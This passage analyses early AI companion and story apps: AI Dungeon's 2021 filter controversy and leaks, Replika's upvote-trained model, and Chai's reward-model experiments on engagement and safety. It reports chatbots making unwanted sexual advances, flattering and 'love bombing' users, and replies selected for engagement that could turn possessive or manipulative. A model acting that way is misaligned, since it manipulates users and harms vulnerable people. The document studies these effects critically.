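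A player on Discord also worried about where the restrictions would end, writing that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content but that it was hard to get invested in a product whose rules could expand arbitrarily.

On the other side, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some moderation decisions are difficult but that this one was not. His position was stronger than a word processor company's would be, because OpenAI's model generated these passages on request and ran on OpenAI's computers. The company was producing the text as well as storing it, so a writer's private notebook is a poor analogy. Another problem for Latitude was that its game depended on a single supplier.

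These are good reasons for blocking the passages, but they don't justify automatic bans based on a filter that flagged a harmless mention of a laptop, and they are weak grounds for reading the rest of someone's private stories. Latitude could have refused to continue a passage and left the player's account alone. OpenAI was partly responsible for the haste. It had let the game run for about nine months without the filters it required of others and then, by Latitude's account, wanted a solution almost immediately.

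Players retaliated with low ratings, and the game's score on Google Play fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. The volunteers who ran an unofficial Discord server had to close it temporarily so they could sleep. Thousands of people joined the Discord server of NovelAI, a new competitor that planned to use GPT-Neo, an openly released model. As a result of OpenAI's stricter policy, the players who left were moving to a model that OpenAI could not monitor or filter.

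### What 188,000 adventures can and can't show

The researcher behind the leaked data, who used the name AetherDevSecOps, found a flaw on 18 April that let anyone download private adventures in bulk. The researcher had found the same flaw before and reported it privately, but it hadn't stayed fixed, so this time they published a report. It came out on 28 April, two days after the filter test, when players were already furious about privacy.

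The download covered every adventure created from 15 to 18 April, 12 million actions in total. The researcher removed multiplayer games, copied adventures, opening scenes, and any adventures beyond a user's fifth. He or she also removed all text written by the AI, because the aim was to show how sensitive the players' own input was. That left 188,000 adventures containing 3.9 million typed actions, or about 21 each.

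A search for listed words then sorted the adventures. "NSFW" stands for "not safe for work".

| Label | What the player had typed at least once | Adventures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | A word with only a sexual use | 59,100 | 31.4% |
| NSFW | Such a word, or one that is NSFW but not always sexual | 87,300 | 46.3% |

WIRED reported the explicit share, 31 per cent. Vice opened its article by saying that roughly half of the game's content was porn, but that was the NSFW share, rounded up. Later in the article, it correctly reported that about a third was explicit and about half was NSFW. The difference between the two categories is some 28,000 adventures in which players used only the ambiguous words.

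The researcher called both percentages lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. That is reasonable for the explicit category, but the list could have overcounted the wider one. If it included ordinary swearing, the story of the ballerina's ankle would have counted as NSFW. A single word among 21 typed actions was enough to label an adventure, so neither figure measures how much of a story was sexual. The researcher also wrote that almost half the user base was involved with NSFW stories, but the percentages count adventures, not people, and one user could account for five adventures.

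With those limits, the analysis is good evidence that sexual play was common and that a large number of players took part willingly. Latitude declined to give WIRED any figures of its own.

The analysis can't show whether the player or the model first made an adventure sexual. One player might ask for a sex scene in the opening minute. Another might mount a dragon, have the model turn the scene sexual, and go along with it using one of the listed words. The analysis would count both adventures as explicit without distinguishing between them. If a third player got the same turn from the model but deleted the passage and flew on to the castle, the analysis wouldn't count that adventure at all, although it is the clearest case of the model introducing sexual content unprompted.

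The original download could have been more informative because it also contained the AI's replies. The researcher deleted it, as the players' privacy required, and published a table of phrases that had appeared in ten or more adventures. For example, players had typed "you summon a" in 1,198 adventures. The table shows how common each phrase was, but not what came before it.

With complete logs, a company could identify the first sexual passage in each adventure and who wrote it, but the writer of that passage isn't always the one who steered the story there. A player who rejects four chaste continuations and keeps a sexual fifth has steered the story without typing anything, and whoever wrote the opening scene may have set up a seduction that the model only continued. The rate of sexual turns in adventures where nothing in the opening, the typed actions or the pattern of retries suggested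 sexual content would be more useful for assessing the model and its training data. Latitude and OpenAI could have calculated this rate, but neither gave such a figure in its public statements about the filter.

The 31 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence for or against blaming the players for what the model wrote. Players' complaints show that unprompted turns happened, starting with the GPT-2 version, but not how often.

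### The contractor's leak

On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that about 100 excerpts from players' stories had appeared on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* gives Latitude's account of how they got there. OpenAI was trying to build a better detector of sexual text about children and needed examples that people had read and labelled. It hired a labelling firm, which used another company called Taskup, and a single Taskup contractor posted the excerpts. OpenAI had passed on the AI Dungeon stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission.

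The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify one of the players, though that information never became public. Latitude doesn't ask for names, but it thought a player might have typed real names and places into an adventure.

The obvious replacement for a crude word list is a classifier, a model that learns to recognise forbidden passages from examples that people have labelled. When those examples come from private stories, someone has to read them, so players who wanted both fewer mistakes and no human readers were making conflicting demands. Volunteers or invented passages could have supplied some of the examples, but this would have taken more time.

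Latitude was slow to tell its players about the leak because its lawyers wanted to finish reporting to European data protection authorities first and OpenAI insisted on approving its public statements. Latitude now calls the delay a mistake. AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability* notes that people often confuse this leak with the security flaw in April. In April an outsider exploited a bug and published only totals, while the May leak came from someone whose job was to read the stories and who published pieces of them. This was close to what players had feared, although the reader didn't work for Latitude.

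### From policing players to filtering replies

By May, OpenAI was requiring Latitude to use its filtering technology after all. In mid-August the two companies agreed on a compromise, according to a Latitude announcement quoted by Techdirt. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the request would go to one of Latitude's own models instead of being blocked. GPT-3 would not continue a story about, for example, two consenting adults, but Latitude's model would, under Latitude's narrower rules. That model was slower, but players got fewer wrong flags and fewer suspensions.

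Latitude ended manual review the same month. It later changed its main AI provider and set up its systems so that they no longer depended on any one company.

Today's rules are very different from those of April 2021. The 2026 version of AI Dungeon's *Community Guidelines* applies to what people publish and exempts private stories, except that Latitude still prevents the AI from producing content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude calls this the Walls Approach. According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, the program generates several possible replies to each input and shows one that passes the filter. If none passes, the player gets a message and some suggestions for continuing. The player faces no penalty, and no human reviews what happened.

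Safe mode is also gone. On another AI Dungeon help page, Latitude concedes that players sometimes ran into uncomfortable situations with it on. Hive, an outside company, now scores the model's replies with a classifier, and players choose how much to allow on a three-step scale similar to film ratings. The strictest step is the default.

Generating several replies works well when the model only occasionally produces a forbidden one. With three independent candidates, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing the filter, the player sees an error once in a thousand turns. If the story has reached a point where 80 per cent of likely continuations are forbidden, all three fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), though a refusal is probably the right result there anyway. The method doesn't help when the filter fails to recognise a bad reply, and generating more candidates makes it more likely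 that one of them gets through.

The failure of 2021 is only weak evidence that filtering can't work on a model that has learned the forbidden material, though some treat it as proof. Latitude wrote that filter in a hurry, applied it to the players' text as well as the model's, and tied bans to it. The company says players now rarely have trouble with its filters. This is some evidence that a better design helps, but Latitude also changed the models, the supplier and the penalties. People also complain less about a wrong flag when they lose one reply than when they lose an account, so fewer complaints may not mean fewer errors.

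A more cautious conclusion is that a filter on such a model has to catch all the unwanted material itself, because nothing earlier in the process makes the model less likely to produce it. Latitude removed the worst stories from its own data, but the model still produced such material. Researchers had already shown that ordinary web text could prompt several models, including OpenAI's, into toxic continuations. Safety tuning or cleaner training data would have left the filter with fewer passages to catch.

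A filter also catches only what its makers thought to look for. In 2021 Latitude and OpenAI were looking for sexual content involving children. The current guidelines also cover how relationships are portrayed. Mild jealousy gets a scenario a Teen rating, systematic manipulation of a partner makes it Mature, and romanticised stalking or control puts it in the adults-only category. But these ratings apply to what people publish and, under the guidelines, don't limit what can happen in an adventure. A scenario about running a village bakery can have the mildest rating and still introduce a possessive husband forty turns in.

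## Replika's live tests and its move from GPT-3 to its own model

In 2021, while Latitude and OpenAI were disputing what GPT-3 could be used to write, Replika was replacing GPT-3 with its own model. Its engineers fine-tuned that model on Twitter conversations, and there is no record of them using gamebooks, light novels or erotica. Users still complained of unwanted sexual advances, so Replika is a useful test of whether fiction in the training data explains this behavior.

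The best record of the move from GPT-3 is *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), a Russian-language slide deck by Replika engineer Denis Fedorenko. The app handled more than 10 million messages a day at the time.

### GPT-3 as one of two speakers

Replika joined the beta test of OpenAI's paid GPT-3 service in 2020. In an interview with TBPN (2025), a technology talk show, Kuyda recalled her first demonstration of the model. Until then, a company that wanted a model to hold a conversation had to train it on conversations. GPT-3 needed only a couple of examples in the prompt.

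Fedorenko's sample prompt begins by introducing a dialogue between two people, Person A and Person B. They exchange greetings, B asks how A is, and the prompt ends with A's label and a colon. GPT-3 then writes A's answer. In the app, the user's messages would replace B's lines, and GPT-3 would keep answering as A.

This gives Person A hardly any character. A Pygmalion prompt described the speaker, but here GPT-3 had only a few polite lines to continue, and a user's endearments would soon outweigh them. The slide may simplify what the app actually sent.

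GPT-3 wrote excellent replies, and OpenAI ran it for Replika. The drawbacks Fedorenko lists are the cost, the lack of direct access to the model for experiments, and the need to comply with OpenAI's terms of use. He doesn't say which terms were a problem. OpenAI's usual requirement to filter sexual content is an obvious candidate, but the cost alone might have been enough reason to switch.

Kuyda gave similar reasons in early 2023 in *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that combined two interviews held about a week apart. She said that other companies' models were expensive, that those companies could change their rules at any time, and that Replika wanted to keep training its models on its users' feedback.

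### A smaller model, judged by votes

The replacement had to match GPT-3's quality, train in a reasonable time on limited hardware and handle the app's traffic. Fedorenko's team started from GPT-2, which anyone could download, and fine-tuned it on the Twitter dialogues. They tried versions with 117 million, 345 million and 774 million parameters, and later one with 1.5 billion, compared with 175 billion in the largest GPT-3.

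The team's offline measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts real replies that it is given to score. For a reply of n tokens it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | the conversation and the reply's earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but a model can score low by accurately predicting dull or unkind replies, if those are what people wrote.

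Replika's team tested models in the app by measuring the share of upvotes on their replies. Users can give any message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Fedorenko notes that quality didn't always rise in step with model size.

The team then trained directly for the live measure. Replika had kept GPT-3's old replies along with users' votes on them, and the engineers trained GPT-2 on the replies that had received an upvote. If a model learned this selection perfectly, its probabilities would be:

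P(reply | message, upvote) = P(reply | message) × P(upvote | reply, message) ÷ P(upvote | message)

Suppose users mention dinner with a friend 100 times, and GPT-3 gives 10 sulky replies and 90 friendly ones. If users upvote three of the sulky replies and nine of the friendly ones, a quarter of the new training examples are sulky, compared with a tenth of the original replies. If they upvote one sulky reply and 27 friendly ones, the share falls to about 4 per cent. The votes can strengthen or weaken a habit, depending on what users like.

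Fedorenko concludes that the finished model surpassed GPT-3 in quality, measured largely by upvotes. This is impressive for a model perhaps a hundredth of the size, but the team had trained it to get upvotes, so the result isn't evidence that its replies were wiser or safer. Fedorenko also doesn't explain how the team assigned users to models or how many of them voted, and people who vote may want different things from people who don't.

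The votes' effect on Replika's style is better documented. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution remarked on how brief its replies were, Kuyda blamed too much training on user feedback, because users liked "shorter, sweeter messages." In *Creating a safe Replika experience*, a blog post published after ChatGPT came out, the company acknowledges that the model can also learn to agree too much, because people upvote replies that agree with them. It may even agree with a user who says they aren't good enough.

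Votes, then, made Replika sweeter and more agreeable by the company's own account. Neither Kuyda nor the blog post mentions users rewarding jealousy.

### Ten candidates and a short memory

The system had to handle 200 requests a second and generate ten candidate replies for each, or 2,000 replies a second. Fedorenko doesn't describe how the app chose among them. Replika's post mentions classifiers that remove harmful candidates, and it would have been natural to rank the rest by how likely they were to get an upvote.

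Such a ranking would have a lot of influence with ten candidates. Mira's reproach, at one reply in ten, would appear among ten candidates about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for four. A ranker that gave reproaches low scores would still almost never select one. The engineers also adjusted the number of candidates to the server load. With three candidates, the chance of a reproach appearing among them falls to 27 per cent, so a Replika's temperament could in principle have changed slightly at busy times.

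They also limited the length of the model's input and output, having found that 100 tokens (about 75 English words) was enough. AI Dungeon gave GPT-3 around ten times as much text.

This is a severe limit for relationship scripts. Sam's week of endearments would be far outside what the model received, and a quarrel could develop only from the last few messages. Some information about the relationship may have come from elsewhere, since, according to Replika's post, the system took the user's relationship with their companion into account when answering. But the model would have had difficulty following a long, novelistic build-up of suspicion, let alone planning one. It could most easily produce unwanted behaviour that fits into one or two lines, such as a sudden advance or a declaration of love.

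### From written lines to generated ones

At launch, according to Kuyda, Replika's messages were about 90 per cent scripts and retrieval and 10 per cent generated text. In retrieval, a model picks the most suitable reply from a stock of perhaps 100,000 existing ones. Kuyda said the generative models of the time were so poor that they might as well have produced words at random. By early 2023, about 90 per cent of the text was generated.

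Those are round figures from a podcast, and Kuyda didn't say when generated text overtook the rest. The direction of the change is believable, though, and it affects how to interpret a user's complaint. A company can read every scripted line before anyone receives it, but Kuyda said that generated text was much harder to control. If a Replika sent a possessive line in 2018, a person may well have written it or left it in the stock of replies, while in 2022 the model had more likely generated it.

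According to Kuyda, users were already taking their Replikas beyond flirting by around 2018, before the change of model, and the company at first tried to stop them. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, so stories in GPT-2's training data can't have started the romance. Kuyda says users led and the company reluctantly followed, which is also the account that suits the company best. But a scripted compliment could have given some users the idea.

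For safety, Replika still used scripted replies instead of generated ones when a user mentioned self-harm. Its classifiers sorted messages into five groups: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult and self-harm. Whether a romantic reply was appropriate depended partly on the relationship.

The company also fine-tuned the model for safety, using several hundred sample answers that its staff had written and labelled on subjects such as racism, violence and sexual abuse. Replika found that this worked reasonably well in short contexts but said it was no cure-all. The subjects it names don't include jealousy or a companion that presses for sex.

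Kuyda described Replika's filters differently in two podcast interviews. In the first, she said they were stricter than OpenAI's. In the second, explaining why the company had just limited erotic role-play, she said users had had access to unfiltered models. Both statements could be true if the strict filters were new, or if the older ones covered hate speech and self-harm but not sex.

### "Love bomb the users"

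In the 2025 interview, TBPN's hosts asked Kuyda about a recent episode in which ChatGPT had flattered its users excessively. She replied that when Replika's models were "dumber", the company had basically "programmed them to love bomb the users", and that ChatGPT's behaviour had reminded her of Replika around 2021. Love-bombing means showering someone with affection, often early in a relationship and often to gain influence over them.

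Kuyda's statement is strong evidence, since she founded the company, that it intended the affection, but what she meant by "programmed" is less clear. She may have meant scripts full of compliments or the training on upvoted replies, which the company was doing in 2021. She went on to call the models very agreeable, which fits training on upvoted replies, and linked the love-bombing to the 2021 Windsor Castle break-in.

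Love-bombing can make a companion's later jealousy more likely. Sam had to supply the endearments that made Mira's reproach likely, but a companion that opens with declarations of love supplies its own. The model's input had room for only about 75 words, so one gushing message could fill a good part of it.

### Fiction by other routes

If the complaints about Replika are accurate, a chatbot can make unwanted advances without being fine-tuned on fiction, which counts against the simplest version of the fiction explanation. Developers therefore can't assume that keeping novels and erotica out of the fine-tuning data will prevent such advances.

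It doesn't entirely rule out fiction as an influence. Some of the web pages GPT-2 was trained on must have contained stories, and fine-tuning on Twitter wouldn't have removed everything the model had learned from them.

Replika's engineers trained GPT-2 on GPT-3 replies that users had upvoted, much as Pygmalion's makers trained their model on Character.AI's replies. Replika's model could also have picked up tender lines this way that GPT-3 had learned from romance novels, without anyone at the company using the novels as training data.

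The Twitter dialogues are another possible source of possessive replies, since people also flirt and quarrel on Twitter. Replika's post gives a total of more than 100 million dialogues, at first from open web data. Nobody has published how many were romantic, so there is no way to tell whether a possessive reply came more from tweets or from fiction in GPT-2's earlier training data.

Fiction also influenced Replika through Kuyda and her users, and removing every novel from the training data would not change that. Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that the best picture of what she wanted to build was Joi, the holographic girlfriend in the film *Blade Runner 2049*. Her users had seen such films too. When the host asked whether the films made people seek romance with an AI or only reflected a natural wish, she said they did both.

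User votes could be a simpler explanation for some of the behaviour. Kuyda estimated that perhaps 40 per cent of users wanted a romantic partner. If they upvoted flirtation, and the company trained one model on everybody's votes, people who wanted only a friend would get a more flirtatious Replika. The podcast's host asked Kuyda whether romantic users were changing the app for others through such feedback. She replied that different groups needed separate products, which neither confirmed nor ruled it out.

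Replika had the models from before and after the vote training, so it could have tested whether the votes caused the advances by sending both models the same neutral messages and counting the advances each made. More advances from the later model would point to the votes. If the earlier model made just as many, the cause would have to be the Twitter data, the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, or the prompt.

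Design is the other well-documented influence. Kuyda argued that an intimate conversation can't be one-sided and that the AI should talk about its own feelings. This is an example of what Knox and colleagues call designing for believability. A companion designed to express feelings can also express hurt feelings, which could easily lead to a complaint about Anna.

The company used at least one of these feelings to discourage heavy use. After about 50 messages, a Replika would act tired and suggest a break, though the user could carry on. Kuyda said that active users sent an average of 100 messages a day, that she wasn't proud of the figure, and that the company never tried to raise it. Selecting for approval could still increase use, however, because a user who feels adored may well stay longer.

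Votes and deliberate design therefore explain Replika's affection and excessive agreement better than fiction does, because the company has described how both worked. The evidence about jealousy is much thinner. Real quarrels on Twitter, stories in the pre-training data and a design that gives the companion feelings could all have contributed, and nothing published about Replika distinguishes their effects.

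### What Replika runs on now

Replika used the small model until at least early 2023. At that time, Kuyda described plans to move everyone to a model with 6 billion parameters and later to one with 20 billion, while paying subscribers would get one with 175 billion. The first figure matches GPT-J, but she didn't name the models. Replika had also begun offering GPT-3 again, as an option users could switch on or off.

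Newer commercial models were harder to use. Kuyda told TBPN that the closed ones had gone through too much reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, and that getting them to talk like humans was extremely difficult. Meta's openly released LLaMA helped greatly because a company could build a good conversational product without training a large model from scratch.

By late 2024, the company was testing several models at once, Kuyda said in Pioneers of AI's *Replika is building your next friend*. A written "constitution" described a good conversation and a good relationship, and the company used it in prompts and in instructions to the people who wrote training examples. She also said that Replika didn't train on users' conversations. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier practice, since an upvoted reply is of little use for training without the message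 it answered. The policy may have changed, or she may not have counted feedback as part of conversations.

The host had set up a Replika as a friend and named it after the fictional detective Nancy Drew. She received an avatar in a red bathing suit and a voice note about how intimate things felt. The company had by then replaced its models and limited erotic role-play, so the tendency toward intimacy probably didn't depend on the old GPT-2, though one person's experience is weak evidence.

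Users had become attached to particular models, and after a backlash over abrupt updates, Replika let them go back to earlier versions. TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025) reports that the company was still running a small model from 2020 for people who refused to switch.

In 2026 Replika launched Replika 2.0, which it describes as its first full rebuild, with a new memory system. According to its help page, Replika now combines its own large language models with other companies' models and scripted dialogue.

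## Chai's live experiments with models trained on novels

Chai deliberately trained its chatbot on fiction, whereas Replika's engineers fine-tuned their model on tweets, so fiction reached it only indirectly, if at all. Chai also tested its chatbot on large, randomly chosen groups of users and published the results in a March 2023 paper by Irvine and colleagues. The paper is the best evidence from any of the early products about what happens when a company selects replies for engagement.

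### Novels instead of ordinary conversation

Chai's chatbot was lit-6B, the version of GPT-J that hakurei had fine-tuned on light novels, erotica and annotated literature. Irvine and colleagues describe the training data only as novels and literature, but a footnote in their paper links to the model's own page, where the erotica is mentioned.

The paper's one-sentence explanation for the choice is that standard conversational data had led to "bland and uninteresting responses", while literature and novels, including screenplays and dialogue, led to more captivating ones. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and it doesn't name the conversational data or explain who judged the replies.

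The claim is still plausible. People in ordinary chats often write things like "not much, you?", and a model trained on those chats will too. Novelists tend to cut such lines and keep the quarrels. If that is why training on novels made the chatbot more captivating, it could also have made its characters more jealous, but Chai published nothing that would show whether either is true.

Many users probably wanted drama. An undated blog post by Chai Research lists storytelling and role-play among the reasons people come to the app, and the company, now called Chai AI, advertises that users write interactive novels (Chai AI, 2026). But the app also offered characters who acted as friends or mentors, and it used one language model for all its characters, with a different prompt for each. Someone looking for a supportive friend therefore got the same novel-trained model as someone acting out a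 vampire romance.

### Turning users' behaviour into a score

Chai mainly wanted to improve retention, the share of new users who are still active on a given day after their first chat, usually the thirtieth. Each test of retention takes a month, so the company used mean conversation length as a faster measure. For m chat sessions it is:

mean conversation length = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ) ÷ m

Here n₁ is the number of messages the user sent in the first session, and so on.

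To train a reward model, Chai needed millions of replies labelled as engaging or not. Paying people to label them would have been slow and expensive, so it took the labels from what users did next. One label, y, recorded whether the user kept chatting:

y = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply, and y = 0 if not

The last K replies in a session counted as failures. A second kind of label was 0 if the user pressed the button to regenerate the reply, and 1 otherwise.

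Chai Research reports that its app produced more than 70 million replies a day, and that users regenerated about 20 per cent of them and edited 3 per cent.

The reward model was a version of GPT-2 with a small extra component that produced a score instead of text. It learned to estimate:

R(reply) = P(y = 1 | the reply and the conversation before it)

The program then showed the user whichever of N candidate replies, normally four, had the highest R.

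The two labels would score Mira's behaviour very differently. Suppose she tells Sam to enjoy his dinner with Anna, and he puts down his phone and goes. The first label marks her reply as a failure because it was the last in the session, but counts a reproach that starts a quarrel as a success. A company that trains only on continued chatting therefore penalises a companion for letting people leave. The second label doesn't mark the friendly goodbye as a failure, but it does mark the reproach as one if Sam asks for another reply.

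### Fifty per cent longer chats

For most tests, Chai randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model and compared mean conversation length over the next twelve hours or more. Because the groups differed only by chance, a large difference in conversation length is good evidence that the reward model caused it. Comparing an app before and after an update would give much weaker evidence.

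The largest gain in average messages per session in the paper's tables is 50.9 per cent (±1.7), from a reward model trained on 12 million replies to predict whether the user would keep chatting. A model trained on the same number of replies to predict retries gained 20.6 per cent.

Between 62,000 and 24 million training examples, each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, with no sign of levelling off. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points, so a company that wants longer chats benefits more from gathering additional user conversations than from enlarging the reward model.

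Part of the gain may have come from discarding bad replies. Chai asked users to rate about 5 per cent of replies on a scale of one to four stars, and 84 per cent of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to identify four-star replies lengthened chats by only 1.2 per cent (±2.5), which could easily be chance. One trained to identify replies with at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8 per cent. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding poor replies matters more than finding the best ones. A small model from 2022 must have produced plenty of nonsense and repetition, and users may well chat longer when a program removes it. Longer chats alone therefore do not prove that a chatbot has become manipulative.

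### An unfinished paper

Irvine and colleagues published their paper with gaps and an inconsistency. They report that setting K to 2 improved conversation length by a further "X%", and they give the gain from sixteen candidates as 13.62 per cent plus or minus "X". An editor's bolded reminder to add a line about why GPT-2 did better than another model remains in the text. In the caption to the main result, they attribute it to a large version of GPT-2, but they later write that the earlier sections used the small one.

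These are signs of haste, but they don't make the measurements wrong. A more serious problem is that similar tests produced different results. The paper reports that the small GPT-2 reward model, with the same chatbot, lengthened conversations by 28.0 per cent (±1.3) in one test and 36.9 per cent (±2.9) in the next. The stated margins don't easily explain the nine-point gap. Users, times of day or the app itself probably differed between the tests, so 50.9 per cent is best read as the result of one test under particular conditions.

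The abstract reports that the method increased mean conversation length by up to 70 per cent, but no table contains that figure. It may come from combining two results, since a 50.9 per cent gain followed by the 13.6 per cent gain from sixteen candidates would make about 71 per cent, though the paper doesn't give this calculation. The company stayed with four candidates in its later tests because sixteen cost more to generate and took longer. In a separate test, one second of added delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

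The measure also leaves out conversations longer than 100 messages. Irvine and colleagues set this limit to get stable results, because a handful of enormous chats would otherwise dominate the average. On 25 October 2022 the platform had 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, about 6,400 had more than 500, and about 500 had more than 5,000. The number of conversations fell with length L roughly as L⁻¹·⁸, and under a pure power law with that exponent the average length is infinite.

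That is a reasonable statistical choice, but it excludes the heaviest users from the headline figures. A quarrel about Anna can develop much further in a chat of 5,000 messages than in one of ten. If the reward model lengthened some people's chats from 90 messages to 900, those chats would drop out of the average.

### Longer chats did not bring the most users back

Chai also ran a thirty-day test with new users, using small GPT-2 reward models trained to predict different things. All changes below are relative to a group with no reward model.

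| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user won't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

A 30.3 per cent increase means that if 100 people would otherwise have been active on day 30, about 130 were. The abstract says the 70 per cent gain in conversation length "translates to" this increase in retention, but the group that showed it had conversations only 16.8 per cent longer.

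The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. Some replies, such as jealous quarrels or messages that always end with a question, may keep people typing but make them less inclined to return. Chai did not report reading the conversations to check this.

This result complicates the argument that engagement pushes companies towards possessive companions. A company that optimises for the length of a single chat has a reason to let Mira pick a fight, but one that wants Sam back next month may do better with replies he doesn't reject. If Sam comes back because he feels guilty about Anna, though, optimising for retention would reward that too.

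### Pygmalion against the novel-trained chatbot

In its last experiment, Chai replaced lit-6B with Pygmalion 6B, another fine-tune of GPT-J, trained mainly on dialogue. Compared with lit-6B without a reward model, conversations were 16.4 per cent longer (±2.7) with Pygmalion alone and 54.3 per cent longer (±3.1) with Pygmalion and a reward model. Adding the reward model to lit-6B gave the 36.9 per cent increase mentioned above.

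Irvine and colleagues found that the effects of the two improvements were roughly additive. Their fitted estimates are 16.7 points for switching to Pygmalion and 37.2 for adding the reward model. In this test, selecting among replies increased conversation length more than twice as much as changing the fine-tuning data.

The Pygmalion result seems to conflict with Chai's reason for choosing literature. If dialogue makes a chatbot bland, a model fine-tuned on dialogue should not have beaten one fine-tuned on novels and erotica. This is probably because the kind of dialogue matters. Chai had rejected standard conversational data, while Pygmalion learned from role-play, which may combine the drama of a story with the turn-taking of a conversation.

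The comparison is of limited help in testing the fiction explanation, because both models may have absorbed fiction during fine-tuning and Chai published only the length of the conversations. Chai had the users and equipment to run a better experiment, which would fine-tune copies of GPT-J on equal amounts of novels, role-play chats and ordinary conversation, then count the possessive replies each copy produced before any selection.

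### What selection could do to possessive replies

The paper shows that a reward model changes which replies users see enough to affect how long they chat and whether they return. It does not show which replies became more common, and it did not measure jealous, possessive or sexual content.

An invented example gives an idea of what is possible. Suppose 5 per cent of the chatbot's candidate replies are possessive declarations such as "You're mine, and Anna can't have you," and the reward model always prefers them. If the candidates are independent, the chance that the user sees one is:

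P = 1 − 0.95ᴺ

A line that the language model writes one time in twenty becomes 18.5 per cent of replies with the usual four candidates, and 56 per cent with sixteen. At that rate, a user could reasonably conclude that the character is obsessed with them.

The result depends heavily on the strength of the preference. If a possessive candidate were only twice as likely to be chosen as a non-possessive one, users would see one in about 8 per cent of replies at N = 4, and the share could never pass 9.5 per cent with any number of candidates. If the reward model always ranked possessive lines last, users would see one only when all four candidates were possessive, or about once in 160,000 replies. Selection can therefore also work as a safeguard, as it now does in AI Dungeon.

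Retraining can make the effect permanent. Irvine and colleagues planned what they called a data flywheel, in which Chai would alternately fine-tune the language model and the reward model on the latest conversations. If the language model learned to copy exactly what users had seen under best-of-four selection, 18.5 per cent of its candidates would be possessive. Another round of best-of-four would raise the share users saw to 56 per cent, the same as choosing from sixteen of the original model's replies, but without the cost or delay of generating sixteen. The effect would also be much harder to trace, because the possessive lines would appear to come from the language model itself.

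A researcher could fairly easily test whether Chai's reward model favoured such lines, because the company released its models, the anonymised conversations and the labels. The test would involve taking a few hundred messages like Sam's, writing a friendly and a possessive reply to each, and checking which ones the reward model scored higher. Chai's papers report no such test.

### Safer replies and returning users

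Chai tested whether making its chatbot safer would drive users away. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) gave each group of new users one of five versions and compared retention after thirty days. They again started from lit-6B, which they found used some unsafe language.

They then fine-tuned it further on what they call safer literature. From that model they made two more versions, one trained on user-edited replies from the app that had passed OpenAI's moderation tool and the other on all the edited replies. The fifth version added a moderation layer to the model trained on all the edits.

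To score safety, the team ran 10,000 replies from each version through toxic-bert, a public classifier that estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. The safety score is:

S = 1 − (average estimated probability that a reply is unsafe)

| Version of the chatbot | Safety score | Retention relative to lit-6B |
|---|---|---|
| lit-6B | 50.5% | (baseline) |
| Further trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
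| Then trained on filtered user edits | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Or trained on all user edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All user edits, with a moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The last version kept the most users and was considerably safer than lit-6B by this measure, which shows that moderation doesn't have to drive users away from a companion app. Players had left AI Dungeon over a filter, but that filter blocked innocent stories and came with bans.

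The other results are mixed. The version trained on all the edits was the least safe of the five, yet it kept more users than the safest one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that learning from users' edits may have mattered more for retention than safety did. They also suggest that the best safety score for retention lies between 62.2 and 70.2 per cent, but that range is far too precise to infer from five versions that differ in several ways.

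The paper gives no margins of error. In the thirty-day test by Irvine and colleagues, the margins were about 4.5 points with at least 10,000 users in each group. If the groups in this paper were similar in size, chance could explain the seven-point gap between filtered and unfiltered edits, and the similar gap between versions with and without a moderation layer. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the improvement over lit-6B, but all four other versions had received extra training, which alone could explain it.

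It's also unclear what the moderation layer did. Lu and colleagues write that it rejected unsafe "user responses", which could mean messages from users or replies to them. If it rejected users' messages, the chatbot may have become safer because people could no longer lead it into unsafe conversations. If it rejected the chatbot's replies, it was an ordinary output filter.

### Safer stories and users' edits

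The same table is somewhat relevant to the fiction explanation, although Chai didn't design the test for that purpose. Further training on safer literature, presumably still mostly fiction, raised the safety score by almost ten points. So a developer may be able to train a model on stories without making it less safe, if the stories are chosen carefully. To confirm this, Chai would have needed to compare the model with a version given the same amount of extra training on unselected literature.

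Users' edits had a larger effect. Chai trained two versions of the same model on edits, and the main difference between them was whether it had removed the edits that the moderation tool flagged. Their safety scores were 24.5 points apart. Lu and colleagues say the unfiltered edits lowered safety by almost five points, but they are comparing that version with lit-6B. It scored 14.3 points lower than the model it was trained from.

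Users who rewrote the chatbot's replies often made them less safe by the classifier's standard, and a model trained on those rewrites then gave everyone less safe replies. Only about 3 per cent of replies were edited, according to the company's blog, so a small and probably unusual group of people could have had a large influence. This is good evidence that user preferences can make a companion's language more threatening or obscene even after its makers have switched to training it on tamer fiction.

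Lu and colleagues provide no evidence about jealousy. They mention a scheme for classifying harmful dialogue that includes jealousy and invasion of privacy in their review of earlier work, but they don't use it in their own measurements. They list hate, sexual content and violence, with some subdivisions, as the categories for filtering the training data. The omission of self-harm is striking because the paper appeared shortly after news of a Belgian user's suicide.

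### Counting words, screening characters

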